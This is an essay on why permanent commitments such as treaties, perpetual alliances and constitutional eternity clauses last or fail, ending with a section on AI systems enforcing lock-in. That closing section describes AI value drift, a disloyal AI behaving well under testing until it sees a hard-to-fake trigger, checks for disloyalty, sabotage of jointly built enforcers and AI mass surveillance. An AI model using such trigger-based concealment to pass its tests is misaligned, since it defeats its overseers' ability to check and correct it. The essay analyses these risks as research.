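In 532 the Roman emperor Justinian paid the Persian king Khosrow 11,000 pounds of gold for a permanent peace. The peace freed Justinian's armies to conquer North Africa and invade Italy. This alarmed Khosrow, who had already received his money, and in 540 he invaded Syria and sacked Antioch. In 562 the two rulers agreed to a fifty-year peace, under which the Romans would eventually pay yearly. It lasted ten years, only two longer than the first, and ended when a new emperor refused to keep paying.

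Henry VII of England and James IV of Scotland backed their perpetual peace of 1502 with a marriage between James and Henry's daughter Margaret, and with the threat that the pope would excommunicate anyone who broke it. But Scotland also had an old alliance with France, and James could not keep both promises once Henry VIII invaded France in 1513. Despite the threat of excommunication, James invaded England that August and died at the battle of Flodden. The marriage proved more useful in the long run, because it allowed James's great-grandson to inherit the English throne in 1603, though only after several more wars between the two kingdoms.

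Hungary signed a treaty of eternal friendship with Yugoslavia in December 1940. A coup in Belgrade the next spring angered Hitler, who decided to invade Yugoslavia and offered Hungary territory it had lost after the First World War. Hungary's prime minister, Pál Teleki, who had supported the treaty, shot himself on 3 April 1941, leaving a letter that accused his country of breaking its word. Hungarian troops entered Yugoslavia eight days later. The government argued that the treaty had ended because Yugoslavia had ceased to exist when Croatia declared independence on 10 April.

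This was roughly an argument from changed circumstances, but a bad one, because German armies had brought about the change with Hungary's cooperation. In both 1513 and 1941, a more important ally was at war with the other party to the treaty and wanted the promise broken.

### Guarantees and grants

Belgium's neutrality had stronger support, because Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia all promised in 1839 to respect it. When France and Prussia went to war with each other in 1870, Britain made each of them promise again, and both kept out of Belgium. Germany invaded in August 1914. Its chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted to parliament that the invasion broke international law but said it was necessary. He is also said to have complained to the British ambassador that Britain was going to war over "a scrap of paper."

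Germany's invasion broke the promise of perpetual neutrality made in 1839. The guarantee still had some effect, since the invasion helped to bring Britain into the war, and Belgium recovered its independence in 1918. But after four years of occupation, Belgians preferred choosing their own allies to returning to neutrality, and the peace settlement ended the 1839 arrangement.

The Panama Canal treaty ended without a breach. In November 1903 newly independent Panama granted the United States "in perpetuity" the use and control of a strip of land ten miles wide. A French engineer, Philippe Bunau-Varilla, signed for Panama hours before the Panamanian delegation reached Washington, and Panamanians resented the terms for decades. After deadly riots in 1964, the United States agreed to negotiate. The two countries signed two new treaties in 1977, and the US Senate approved each with one vote to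 spare. The Canal Zone ceased to exist in October 1979, and Panama took over the canal on the last day of 1999. One of the new treaties made another permanent commitment, declaring the canal permanently neutral.

Unlike Panama, Cuba has not managed to end the US grant at Guantánamo, although its communist government calls the lease illegitimate and refuses the rent. Both grants could end by agreement, but the United States came to think that agreeing was in its interest only in Panama. The Guantánamo treaty is unusually durable because the United States already occupies the land and doesn't need a court or Cuba's goodwill to keep it.

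At Fort Laramie in 1868, the United States and the Sioux agreed that war between them would cease for ever. The treaty reserved a large area for the Sioux, including the Black Hills, and required the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men for any later sale of that land to be valid. This demanding rule had a similar purpose to the special majorities that protect parts of constitutions.

An army expedition reported gold in the Black Hills in 1874, and miners poured in. After war broke out in 1876, Congress cut off food to the Sioux until they gave up the hills. Government commissioners obtained signatures from only about a tenth of the men, but Congress took the land by statute in February 1877. In 1903 the US Supreme Court ruled in a similar case that Congress could override treaties with Native American nations. In 1980 the Court awarded the Sioux compensation, about $105 million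 with interest, which they have refused because they want the land.

The Sioux were dealing with a state that controlled the army, wrote the statutes and appointed the judges. A three-quarters rule gave them a strong legal claim but no way to enforce it, and the only court that could hear the claim awarded them money a century later.

### Leaving on six months' notice

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's nuclear missiles. Its duration was unlimited, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. Helfer notes that the departing state is the only judge of whether they have. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice, saying that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against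 terrorists and hostile smaller states. The treaty ended the following June. Russia called the decision a mistake and, a day after the treaty ended, announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an agreement to cut nuclear weapons.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had a similar exit clause. It banned all land-based American and Soviet missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991 under mutual inspection. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and Russia denied it. The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left that August. If the accusation was true, Russia had secretly broken the treaty years before the United States formally withdrew.

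The treaty's main achievement, the destruction of missiles on both sides, could not be undone after the treaty ended, but both sides began developing new ones.

The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines also has unlimited duration and a six-month notice period. A state that leaves must fully explain its reasons to the others, and if it is at war when its notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends. More than 160 countries had joined, and none had left until Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed opinion among Russia's neighbours. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February, while Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. The five that left argued that they might need mines to defend their borders against Russia, which had never joined the ban.

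Ukraine could not leave in this way because it was already at war. The convention's drafters had foreseen that governments would want mines most in wartime and had barred withdrawal during that period. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention instead. The convention makes no provision for suspension, and several members objected. The rule stopped neither Ukraine nor the states that could still leave lawfully in peacetime.

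### India puts a treaty "in abeyance"

The Indus Waters Treaty, which India and Pakistan signed in September 1960, has no exit clause and remains in force until the two governments ratify another treaty ending it. It gives India the use of three eastern rivers in the Indus basin and gives Pakistan most of the water of three western ones, which flow through Indian-administered territory first. The treaty survived wars in 1965, 1971 and 1999.

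In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and declared the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" stopped supporting cross-border terrorism. India did not denounce the treaty or follow any procedure in it.

A five-member court of arbitration in The Hague ruled on India's suspension of the Indus Waters Treaty on 31 August 2026. India did not take part. Hussain (2026), in *Pakistan Wins Indus Waters Battle at The Hague*, reports that the judges unanimously rejected every ground India had cited in public, including its sovereignty, terrorism, Pakistan's alleged refusal to renegotiate, and changes in population, energy needs and climate. They held that the treaty "remains fully in force." Their rejection of the argument from changed circumstances is consistent with the Danube judgment. The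 judges also ordered India to curb work on two hydropower projects in Kashmir, according to CNA's *Tribunal says India cannot withdraw from water treaty with Pakistan* (2026).

India rejected the ruling and maintained that the treaty was still suspended (Sam, 2026, *India Rejects Hague Arbitration Award, Insists Indus Waters Treaty Remains Suspended*). Its terms had not changed by October (Business Standard, 2026, *The river in between*). Pakistan has a strong legal case, but India is upstream and controls the dams. For now, India lacks the reservoirs to hold back much of the western rivers, and this may protect Pakistan's water for longer than the ruling does.

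### Leaving and cheating

Helfer thinks political scientists confuse exit with breach when they call both "defection". A state that leaves under an exit clause acts openly and lawfully. Nobody can sue it under the treaty for what it does afterwards, and the other members have no right to retaliate as they could against a breach. But it loses its vote, its seat on the treaty's committees and its say in future changes. A state that breaks a treaty keeps all of these, and if it cheats secretly, it may also keep benefiting from everyone else's compliance.

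India's conduct doesn't fit either description neatly. Helfer calls it a "noisy" breach when a state openly stops complying to force a revision, and says this is likely to harm the state more than leaving lawfully would. India had wanted to renegotiate the treaty before the attack, but could not threaten to leave because the treaty had no exit clause. It had to choose between complying, waiting for Pakistan's consent and breaking the treaty.

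Leaving a treaty lawfully harms a state less than breaching it, but it still has consequences. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, compared how often states ratified treaties with a departing state before and after it left. The remaining members of the abandoned treaty ratified 7–8% fewer treaties with the departing state afterwards, while states that had never belonged to it showed no such change. This suggests that those who lose by a departure resent it, while others pay little attention to the departing state's reputation. A powerful country could easily decide that leaving is worth a loss of this size.

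Some states have left treaty organizations when the rules did not allow it. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although the UN Charter has no exit clause, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization around 1950. Helfer found that such states usually came back within a few years. All sides then agreed to describe the absence as a pause in participation, which kept the rule against leaving intact, and some of the returning states paid part of the fees they had missed.

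Countries often return after lawful exits too. In Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization*, the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas count 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022. About half of the departing countries later rejoined, and two-thirds of the withdrawals were attempts to negotiate changes. The two researchers know of no organisation that has refused to let a member leave, even where its founding treaty had no exit provision. The legal presumption against leaving treaties without exit provisions therefore seems to have little practical effect, at least for organisations.

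### Does an exit clause make a treaty last longer?

Governments are more willing to join a treaty, and to promise more in it, if an exit clause lets them leave when things turn out badly. The clause also allows a state whose interests change to leave openly instead of staying and breaking the rules year after year. But it lets a state leave as soon as compliance becomes inconvenient, too, and if its partners expect this, they will invest less in the treaty. For example, a country is unlikely to dismantle its missile defences if its rival can leave the treaty and start building some next year.

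Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, makes a related case for fixed terms. Her example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which divided the export market by quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted flexibility. The two sides could agree because the quotas would last only a few years. Governments renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% over that time. The cooperation lasted about twenty-five years under these temporary agreements.

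Koremenos also thinks a long life can be a sign that a treaty requires very little of its members. The United States has ratified human rights treaties of indefinite duration that hardly require it to change its behaviour, whereas the short-term coffee agreements required far more of their members. A treaty that requires so little can stay in force for a long time without anyone wanting to leave.

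A treaty with a fixed term lapses unless its parties renew it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 and nothing replaced it. A treaty of unlimited duration continues until a government decides to act against it, and governments tend to put off decisions that difficult.

The available statistics don't show whether exit clauses make treaties last longer. Helfer excluded treaties without such clauses, so his data have no comparison group. Koremenos found that states use time limits more when the future is uncertain, but she did not test whether the limits make cooperation last. Even a direct comparison would have the same problem as research on eternity clauses, because states choose exit clauses for agreements they expect to be difficult, and those agreements might end sooner even if the clauses helped.

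Whether a treaty survives a withdrawal probably depends heavily on how many parties it has. The ABM and INF treaties ended when the United States left, because each depended on two nuclear powers limiting themselves together. The landmine ban continued after five members left. In her research on more than 500 international organisations, von Borzyskowski found that withdrawals generally did not lead to an organisation's end, though the departure of founding members could hasten it. When economically powerful states left, the organisation often survived, sometimes because it reformed and they returned.

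An exit clause is therefore probably worth including in a treaty with many members, because one government can leave while the treaty still binds the rest. In a treaty between two rivals, the clause makes it easy for either side to end the treaty lawfully, and the other side mainly gains warning. Six months' notice gives that side enough time to negotiate or prepare, and more time than Yugoslavia had in 1941.

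## Which permanent commitments have lasted, and why?

A few permanent commitments have lasted for centuries, but whether they are good models for new ones depends on why they lasted. There are at least four possible explanations, and each would leave different evidence.

- Self-enforcement: the people who could break the commitment do better by keeping it. If so, it should fail soon after the benefits stop.
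- A veto: someone who gains from the commitment can block any change. It should then hold even when powerful people want to end it, and fail once the veto holder loses power.
- Loose wording: people can reread the text as their needs change. Practice should then have changed a great deal while the words stayed the same.
- Lack of interest: nobody has wanted to break it. In that case there should be no record of serious attempts or plans to do so.

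The table applies these tests to six well-known cases.

| Commitment | Served those who could break it? | Veto holder | Loose wording? | Who wanted to break it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-Portuguese alliance, 1386 | Usually | None | Yes | Both sides at times |
| Franco-Swiss peace, 1516 | Until 1792 | None | Not very | France in 1798 |
| US Senate guarantee, 1789 | Most states | Each state | No | Congress after the Civil War |
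| Canandaigua treaty, 1794 | At first | None | No | The US government, over land |
| Norway's "spirit" clause, 1814 | It cost them little | A third of parliament | Very | The king in the 1820s |
| Swiss neutrality, 1815 | Usually | None | Yes | German planners in 1940 |

### Why a ruler with an army might obey

In the 1990s, the political scientist Barry Weingast developed the best-known theory of self-enforcing constitutions. In his model, a ruler faces two groups of citizens who can stop an abuse of power only by resisting together.

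Suppose the ruler takes property worth 3 from the first of two groups, and each group loses 1 if it resists. The first group gains from resisting if it can count on the second group's help, because it gets back 3 and loses only 1. The second group has lost nothing so far. It should help only if staying quiet would raise its own chance of losing 3 later by more than a third, because a one-third chance of losing 3 is an expected loss of 1. The ruler can also pay the second group not to help, using some of what he took from the first.

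If a constitution makes clear which acts both groups will resist, the ruler won't attempt them, and no outside enforcer is needed. But the arrangement lasts only while each group expects the other to resist.

### Norway's "spirit"

Norway's clause protecting the principles and "spirit" of its 1814 constitution is the oldest eternity clause still in force, but Norwegians have often amended the rest of the text. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) reports 316 amendments in 67 different years. A committee report to Norway's parliament, the Stortinget, counts more than 320 by September 2023 (*Rapport fra Utvalget til å utrede prosedyren for grunnlovsendringer*). The latest changes, on the armed forces, foreign affairs and the regency, passed on 3 November 2026 (Stortinget, *Behandlet grunnlovsforslag*, 2026).

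Many of the amendments were so fundamental that if they didn't change the constitution's spirit, it's hard to imagine what would. The original constitution limited the vote largely to property owners and officials, made Lutheranism the state religion and barred Jews from the country. Stortinget admitted Jews in 1851, gave most men the vote in 1898 and women an equal vote in 1913, and loosened the state's ties to the church in 2012. In May 2014 it added a set of human rights, in a revision that NewsInEnglish.no's *Constitution gets historic overhaul* (2014) called the most comprehensive since 1814.

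*Old and Protected?* (Smith 2011) points out that the amendments also affect what the clause protects. Lawyers have to work out the constitution's principles from its current text, so a principle protected in 1814 may no longer be. Smith's main example is the monarchy, whose role has shrunk through amendments and changing ideas about what a hereditary king is for.

Norway's eternity clause has probably never blocked anything by itself. The strongest candidate is from the 1820s, when King Carl Johan, who ruled both Norway and Sweden, proposed thirteen constitutional changes. The most important was an absolute royal veto, according to *Norway* (1900), an official handbook for the Paris exhibition. Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, rejected the veto. In 1824 it also refused to create a new nobility, "with reference to the constitution" (Redvaldsen 2015, *A Mere Ribbon of Silk*). But it could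 have done both without the clause, because members could defeat any amendment by denying it a two-thirds majority, and another article already ruled out new hereditary privileges.

Since about 1900, Norwegian lawyers have assumed that the clause doesn't legally limit parliament. In 1923, parliament's constitutional committee described it as more of a pious wish than a binding rule. The courts also leave the matter to parliament, although Norway's Supreme Court was the second in the world to review legislation, according to Langford and Berge (2019) in *Norway's Constitution in a Comparative Perspective*. The clause didn't stop seven members of parliament from four parties from formally proposing a republic in the 2015–16 session. Norway still has a king because most members of parliament want to keep the monarchy.

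The constitution as a whole has survived much harder tests than the clause has. When Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905, Stortinget changed 27 provisions and repealed five others without following the amendment procedure. After Germany invaded in 1940, King Haakon VII told his ministers that he would abdicate if they advised him to accept Vidkun Quisling's puppet government. Ginsburg and Melton think flexibility was perhaps the main reason the constitution lasted. They also argue that people who helped make a constitution are more willing to defend it together. Norwegians in the nineteenth century also had a practical reason to defend theirs, because it was their best legal argument against Swedish control.

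The constitution devoted 19 of its 110 articles to royal succession and regency but did not state whether the king could veto amendments. This gap led to a long conflict, which parliament won in 1884 by impeaching the king's ministers. According to Science Norway, the constitution's loose wording let later generations reinterpret it.

Loose wording also best explains why the "spirit" clause has lasted, since Parliament has had little reason to repeal a clause that doesn't stop it from doing anything.

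### Two senators for every state

The US Constitution's guarantee of equal Senate votes leaves much less room for interpretation, since a state either has two senators or doesn't. The larger states also have more reason to object than they did in 1790, when Virginia had about thirteen times as many people as Delaware. California now has almost seventy times as many as Wyoming.

The guarantee gives each state a veto over the loss of its equal vote in the Senate, but the ordinary amendment rule may be enough to protect that vote. Thirteen of the fifty states can block any constitutional amendment, and more than thirteen gain from equal representation. The guarantee would matter only if nearly all the small states agreed to give up their advantage and one or two refused. This has never happened, so nobody knows whether the guarantee adds anything to the ordinary rule.

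The Constitution says no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but the southern states could not enforce this veto after losing the Civil War. In December 1865 the Republican majority in Congress refused to seat their senators, arguing that the states had forfeited their rights by rebelling. Congress then passed the Fourteenth Amendment without them and required most of them to ratify it before they could return. Some had no senators again until 1870 or later.

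A temporary ban on amendments in the same article of the Constitution is a better test. Until 1808, no amendment could affect the clause that stopped Congress from prohibiting the import of enslaved people. Congress passed a prohibition in 1807 that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed, so lack of interest can't explain why the protection lasted its full term. The southern states could have blocked an earlier amendment, but the fixed date probably also made it easier for opponents of the trade to wait. Traders brought in tens of thousands more captives in the meantime.

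### Alliances, payments and mountains

England and Portugal promised each other perpetual friendship and military help in the Treaty of Windsor of 1386. Their alliance is often described as the oldest still in force, but it has had long interruptions. From 1580 to 1640 the kings of Spain also ruled Portugal, and English ships attacked Portuguese ports and cargoes. In 1890 Britain threatened Portugal to make it give up its claims to a large area of southern Africa. In 1961 Britain declined to fight when India seized the Portuguese colony of Goa.

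The alliance between England and Portugal lasted partly because each government could decide what friendship required at the time. Portugal stayed neutral in the Second World War but let Britain use bases in the Azores from 1943. Since either side could ignore the treaty when necessary, neither had much to gain from formally ending it. The two countries also often had the same rivals, first Spain and later France, so they seldom had to choose between each other and another ally, as James IV of Scotland did when he broke his perpetual peace with England to support France.

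The Franco-Swiss peace of November 1516 required more from both sides. France had defeated the Swiss at Marignano the year before, but King Francis I still paid them a large sum and promised yearly payments to the cantons. Another treaty in 1521 let France recruit Swiss soldiers. France kept paying because it wanted these soldiers, who were some of Europe's best infantry, and the cantons' leading families got pensions and army commissions. Yearly payments alone would not have been enough to make the peace last, since the Roman–Persian peace of 562 included them and lasted only ten years.

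In August 1792 revolutionaries in Paris killed hundreds of the king's Swiss Guards, and France disbanded its other Swiss regiments. Early in 1798 French armies invaded Switzerland, partly for the Alpine passes and the treasury of Bern. The peace had lasted 281 years, but it ended less than six years after the soldier trade that had supported it. This is the best evidence for self-enforcement among the six cases, although the revolution changed so much else in France that the end of the soldier trade can't be the whole explanation.

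French invaders gave Switzerland a constitution with Europe's first eternity clause, which required the government to always be a representative democracy. The Swiss replaced the constitution within five years.

In 1815 the European powers recognised Switzerland's perpetual neutrality, and they later did much the same for Belgium. Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 but not Switzerland. The legal promises were similar, so they can't explain most of the difference. Belgium offered an easy route from Germany towards Paris, whereas Switzerland had mountains and a large citizen army. German officers did draft plans to invade Switzerland in 1940, so lack of interest doesn't explain why Germany never invaded. But an invasion would have been difficult, and it would have endangered the railway tunnels, arms supplies and financial services that Switzerland provided to Germany.

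The Swiss have also changed what they mean by neutrality. They joined the League of Nations in 1920 on condition that they would take part only in economic sanctions, stayed out of the United Nations until 2002, and adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia in 2022. Their constitution requires the government to protect neutrality but doesn't define it. With a stricter definition, one of these decisions might have led them to abandon neutrality altogether.

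### Yearly cloth and a flooded valley

In November 1794, at Canandaigua, New York, the United States and the Six Nations of the Iroquois agreed to permanent peace. The United States promised never to claim the Six Nations' lands or disturb them there. It also promised to spend $4,500 a year, for ever, on clothing, animals, tools and other goods for them. The US government was fighting other Native nations in Ohio and needed the Iroquois to stay out of the war.

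The United States still delivers cloth to Haudenosaunee nations every year under the 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua. The cloth is now mostly cheap muslin, because the annual sum is fixed and inflation has removed most of its value. Many recipients value the delivery as an acknowledgement that the treaty is still in force.

The United States still keeps the part of the treaty that costs it $4,500 a year, but it broke the promise about land to build a dam. In the 1960s the government built the Kinzua Dam on the Allegheny River, flooding about 10,000 acres of Seneca land and forcing some 600 people to move. The Seneca, one of the Six Nations, had gone to court, but the judges held that Congress could override the treaty.

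### Buying time

A clause that can't stop a determined government for ever may still delay it, and even a few years' delay can be useful. The legal scholars Rosalind Dixon and David Landau defend limits on amendment partly on this ground. If a leader first has to win over a court or call a convention, opponents have time to organise, allies may change their minds and voters may elect someone else.

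In Colombia, for example, the ruling against Álvaro Uribe's referendum came only three months before the presidential election, so he had no time to arrange a constituent assembly instead.

Norway's amendment procedure also relies on delay. An ordinary law can pass in about a week, but members must propose a constitutional amendment during the first three years of a four-year term, and the Storting can vote on it only after the next election. According to the committee's report, the delay, and the knowledge that it is coming, should prevent hasty decisions. The delay has probably restrained Norwegian politicians more than the "spirit" clause.

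El Salvador's old rule required two successive assemblies to approve a constitutional amendment, but it didn't require the first vote to come before the election between them. Nayib Bukele's allies held the first vote on their new amendment procedure in April 2024, after voters had already elected the next assembly, so voters had no chance to respond before the second vote. Norway's deadline for proposals would have prevented this.

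But the delay is less useful to Norwegian voters than it could be. The committee found that they often can't tell which parties support a proposal, because the Storting votes on it only after the election. It recommended adding a first vote before the election, in which a proposal would need the support of a third of the members to proceed.

Delay works only if a government's opponents are free to campaign in the meantime and some voters or officials are willing to change sides. A popular president can use the same months to replace judges. Delay also protects bad rules as effectively as good ones. The American slave trade, for example, was protected for twenty years.

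### Did the survivors last because they were rigid?

Most of the commitments that have lasted did so because people could adapt them. Norway's parliament rewrote the constitution but left its eternity clause in place, the Swiss redefined neutrality, and Britain and Portugal ignored their alliance when it suited them. The main exception is the guarantee of equal representation for US states in the Senate, but it is one rigid rule in a constitution that has otherwise changed a great deal. Ginsburg and Melton argue that the US Constitution has survived with so few amendments only because judges have updated it.

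Flexibility does not always preserve a commitment, though. Who gets to adapt a commitment may matter more than how flexible its wording is. Louis XIV's officials reinterpreted the Edict of Nantes until it protected almost nothing, and then he revoked it. French Protestants had no say in this. In Norway, the people who reinterpreted the constitution had to face voters, who were a growing share of the population.

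These six cases are famous because they lasted, so they are as biased a sample as a list of famous failures. Researchers could instead track strict and vague promises made at about the same time and record whether people still kept the original promise. By that measure, Norway's clause would score badly against the aims of an 1814 delegate who wanted a Lutheran state closed to Jews, but well against the aims of one who mainly wanted Norwegians to govern themselves.

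## How could AI systems hold a commitment in place?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could remove two limits on permanent commitments. The first is that later generations cannot ask the founders what they meant. Norway's parliaments, for example, have decided for themselves what the delegates of 1814 meant by the "spirit" of their constitution. The second is that even clear instructions need judges, officials and soldiers willing to follow them in every generation.

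Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They make three claims. With AGI, people could preserve a detailed account of almost any goal without losing information. With enough investment, they could also build institutions out of AI systems that would pursue the goal faithfully until an outside force stopped them. If most of the world's military and economic powers agreed to set up and arm such an institution, it could last for millions of years, perhaps trillions. This would be an extreme case of lock-in, where some important feature of the future becomes very unlikely to change.

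The three researchers claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They accept that almost nobody may choose to build an institution whose goal they could never change, and they don't claim that such an institution would be possible as soon as AGI exists.

### Storing what a commitment means

Readers can't question a text about cases its authors never considered. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, whose authors recorded too little for anyone to work out what they would have thought about new technologies. They propose storing a mind that can answer. It could be a whole-brain emulation (a computer simulation of a particular person's brain) or an AI system that the founders had trained by discussing many borderline cases with it.

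The founders of the imaginary republic with no standing army could discuss a thousand examples with an AI system, such as border guards, armed drones and a gendarmerie with tanks, and explain why they feared armies. Two centuries later, officials could start up the stored system, describe a new kind of force and ask whether Article 9 allows it. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to a US Supreme Court that could consult the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton.

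This works only if the interpreter can learn enough about a changed world to judge it without changing its view of the goal. Somebody also has to describe the case to the interpreter, and a slanted description could decide the answer. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore run several copies and give each a different summary, with the arguments in a different order. If the answers depend on the order, the institution knows something is wrong. It could also show a less informed copy a short, accurate account of what a better informed copy had decided. If the less informed copy is sure that the decision breaks a rule it never wanted broken, the better informed copy's goals have probably changed.

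But founders often disagree about what they meant, as the judges who created India's basic structure doctrine did. A stored AI interpreter would settle such disagreements in favour of whoever trained it, so politicians would have good reason to fight over its training as well as the text.

### Copies and majority votes

Copying the stored system accurately is the easy part. Computers hold data as discrete numbers, so a copy can be exact, and error-correcting codes repair the occasional damaged digit. The simplest method keeps several copies and takes the majority value for each digit. Calculations can use the same method, with several machines doing each part and passing on the most common result. With error correction, a calculation of *w* steps takes roughly *w* × log *w* steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the extra work per step. If the institution keeps copies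 in many places, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

Finnveden and colleagues would also use majority votes for difficult judgments. AI systems with slightly different backgrounds would each decide independently, which would remove errors that are effectively random. Suppose three judges each err 1% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or all three do:

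3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

With five judges, at least three have to err at once, and the chance falls to about 0.001%.

To estimate survival, suppose that one dangerous question comes up each year and that a single wrong answer would end the commitment. The last column of the table adds a flaw shared by all the judges, which makes them all wrong in the same 0.1% of cases. Each judge's other errors, which occur in 0.9% of cases, remain independent.

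| Judges | Majority errs, if all errors are independent | Even chance of lasting | Even chance of lasting, with the common flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 years | 69 years |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2,300 years | 560 years |
| 5 | 0.001% | 70,000 years | 690 years |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 2 million years | 690 years |

If the errors are independent, seven fairly reliable judges are enough for the million-year target, which requires a yearly hazard rate below 0.00007%. With the common flaw, even a thousand judges can't get the error rate below 0.1%. Identical copies given identical information all make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them would err 1% of the time, as often as one would.

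Finnveden and colleagues point out that error correction assumes errors are independent, which isn't true if, for example, a meteor hits the computer and damages everything in it at once. Independence is probably much harder to achieve for judgments than for hardware. AI systems that learned from the same data may share blind spots, and different experiences afterwards won't necessarily remove them. A politician who found an argument that fooled one AI judge could use it on all the others.

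### Resetting systems before their goals change

Value drift is gradual change in the goals that a person, institution or AI system acts on. Error correction can't prevent it, because error correction protects data from accidental damage, and drift can happen while a system is working normally. An enforcer has to keep learning about new weapons, companies and people. Learning sometimes changes people's goals, because those goals seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and beliefs, and it could change an AGI's goals in the same way.

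For short tasks, the institution could keep resetting each system to a state it had already tested. For work that takes long experience, such as designing new machines, it could have less experienced copies approve every design. It could also test systems in simulated crises, or in situations where they should report a colleague.

However, testers can't simulate everything. A disloyal system could behave well until it saw something that is easy to recognise but practically impossible to fake, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody has managed to factorise. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising any system that encounters something unprecedented, and examining systems' internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could develop AGI transparent enough to be examined this way.

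An institution that still feared drift could block any argument that made its systems behave oddly. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophical and technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth because a civilisation could achieve it by stagnating. But a government couldn't preserve every kind of commitment this way. If its constitution guaranteed free debate, for example, stopping troublesome arguments from reaching its enforcers would break that guarantee.

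### Replacing the staff and defending the system

A government can never be sure that its human supporters will stay loyal. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write that it would be much easier to secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters. In the plan that Finnveden and colleagues describe, AI systems do every job an institution needs to survive, from commanding troops to producing electricity. People could still strike or mutiny, but that would not bring the institution down.

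To show that it could also survive active attacks, they assume it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then afford to watch everyone. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's, which comes to about $88,000 a year for each person under constant surveillance. The price of computation had historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. If that continued, the yearly cost per person after ten years would be between $300 and $15,000.

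Much less surveillance might be enough. The institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving for space without permission. The three researchers worry less about natural disasters, since machines can run on nuclear power if dust from a volcano or an asteroid blocks the sun. They doubt that so little control would be enough mainly because of cybersecurity, since a single hack might do more damage where power is concentrated.

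They consider their arguments about storing information and fending off attacks solid. They are less certain about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the intended goal in the first place) and about preventing value drift afterwards. They know of no convincing reason why complete stability would be impossible, but they can't list and rule out every source of drift.

### An enforcer that rivals build together

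The argument assumes a dominant institution, but it may also apply to a world without a single ruler. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could create a dominant institution by agreement. If they can settle on a compromise, they could design an AI system whose goal is to uphold it, and give that system enough military power to do so.

*freeing thucydides*, a 2026 essay, explains why states might want AI to enforce their commitments. Two rivals could both save money by disarming, but whichever disarms first has only the other's word that it won't attack. Courts and police make promises believable within a country, but great powers have no such enforcer, as the Indus dispute showed. The essay credits Buck Shlegeris with the idea that AI could end this kind of rivalry.

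Fin Moorhouse gives an example of how much the rivals might gain from a deal in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of becoming dominant, and the winner will control 10,000 units of future resources while the loser controls one. If each country values every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 is two tenfold steps above 1 and two below 10,000. An even split would give each country about 5,000 units. Both should therefore want a deal while they are unsure who will win, but the country that pulls ahead will later be tempted to break it.

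Moorhouse describes two ways AI could remove this temptation. Each country could install AI systems that would damage its own interests if its government cheated, or the two countries could build an independent military force controlled by AI systems bound to the terms. LawAI's *Treaty-Following AI* explores a more modest possibility, AI agents that carry out their users' instructions except where this would violate a designated treaty. MacAskill points out that a treaty between two countries would need every military and police AI in both to be aligned with it, and that each country would need a way to check this.

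The hardest part may be verifying what a rival government's enforcement system really does. Moorhouse notes that this could be as difficult as checking for cheating directly. *freeing thucydides* concedes that inspecting an AI model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, doesn't by itself show how the model will behave. One side could also secretly sabotage a system that both had trained together. The essay argues that governments don't need certainty, only enough confidence that the deal is better than the alternative.

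This is a reasonable answer for an agreement that lasts ten years. It is weaker for a permanent one, because a country that discovers the sabotage later may have given up the weapons it needs to respond. One commenter on the essay also warned that as the stakes rise, the fear of losing could become intolerable and lead the rivals to fight instead of negotiate. Moorhouse is "fairly unsure" that such a deal is possible, though more hopeful than not. He suggests that time limits could make it less risky, though the commitment would then no longer be permanent. He cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after thirty years.

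### Does the argument assume what it needs?

The plan depends on alignment, which nobody has solved. Finnveden and colleagues agree, but think lock-in needs only an easier version of the solution. Human-level systems would be enough, so the institution wouldn't have to align anything far more intelligent than people. It could also accept AI systems whose goals are close to the intended ones. And it could use slow and expensive methods, because it could ban any cheaper but less reliable AI that might compete with its own.

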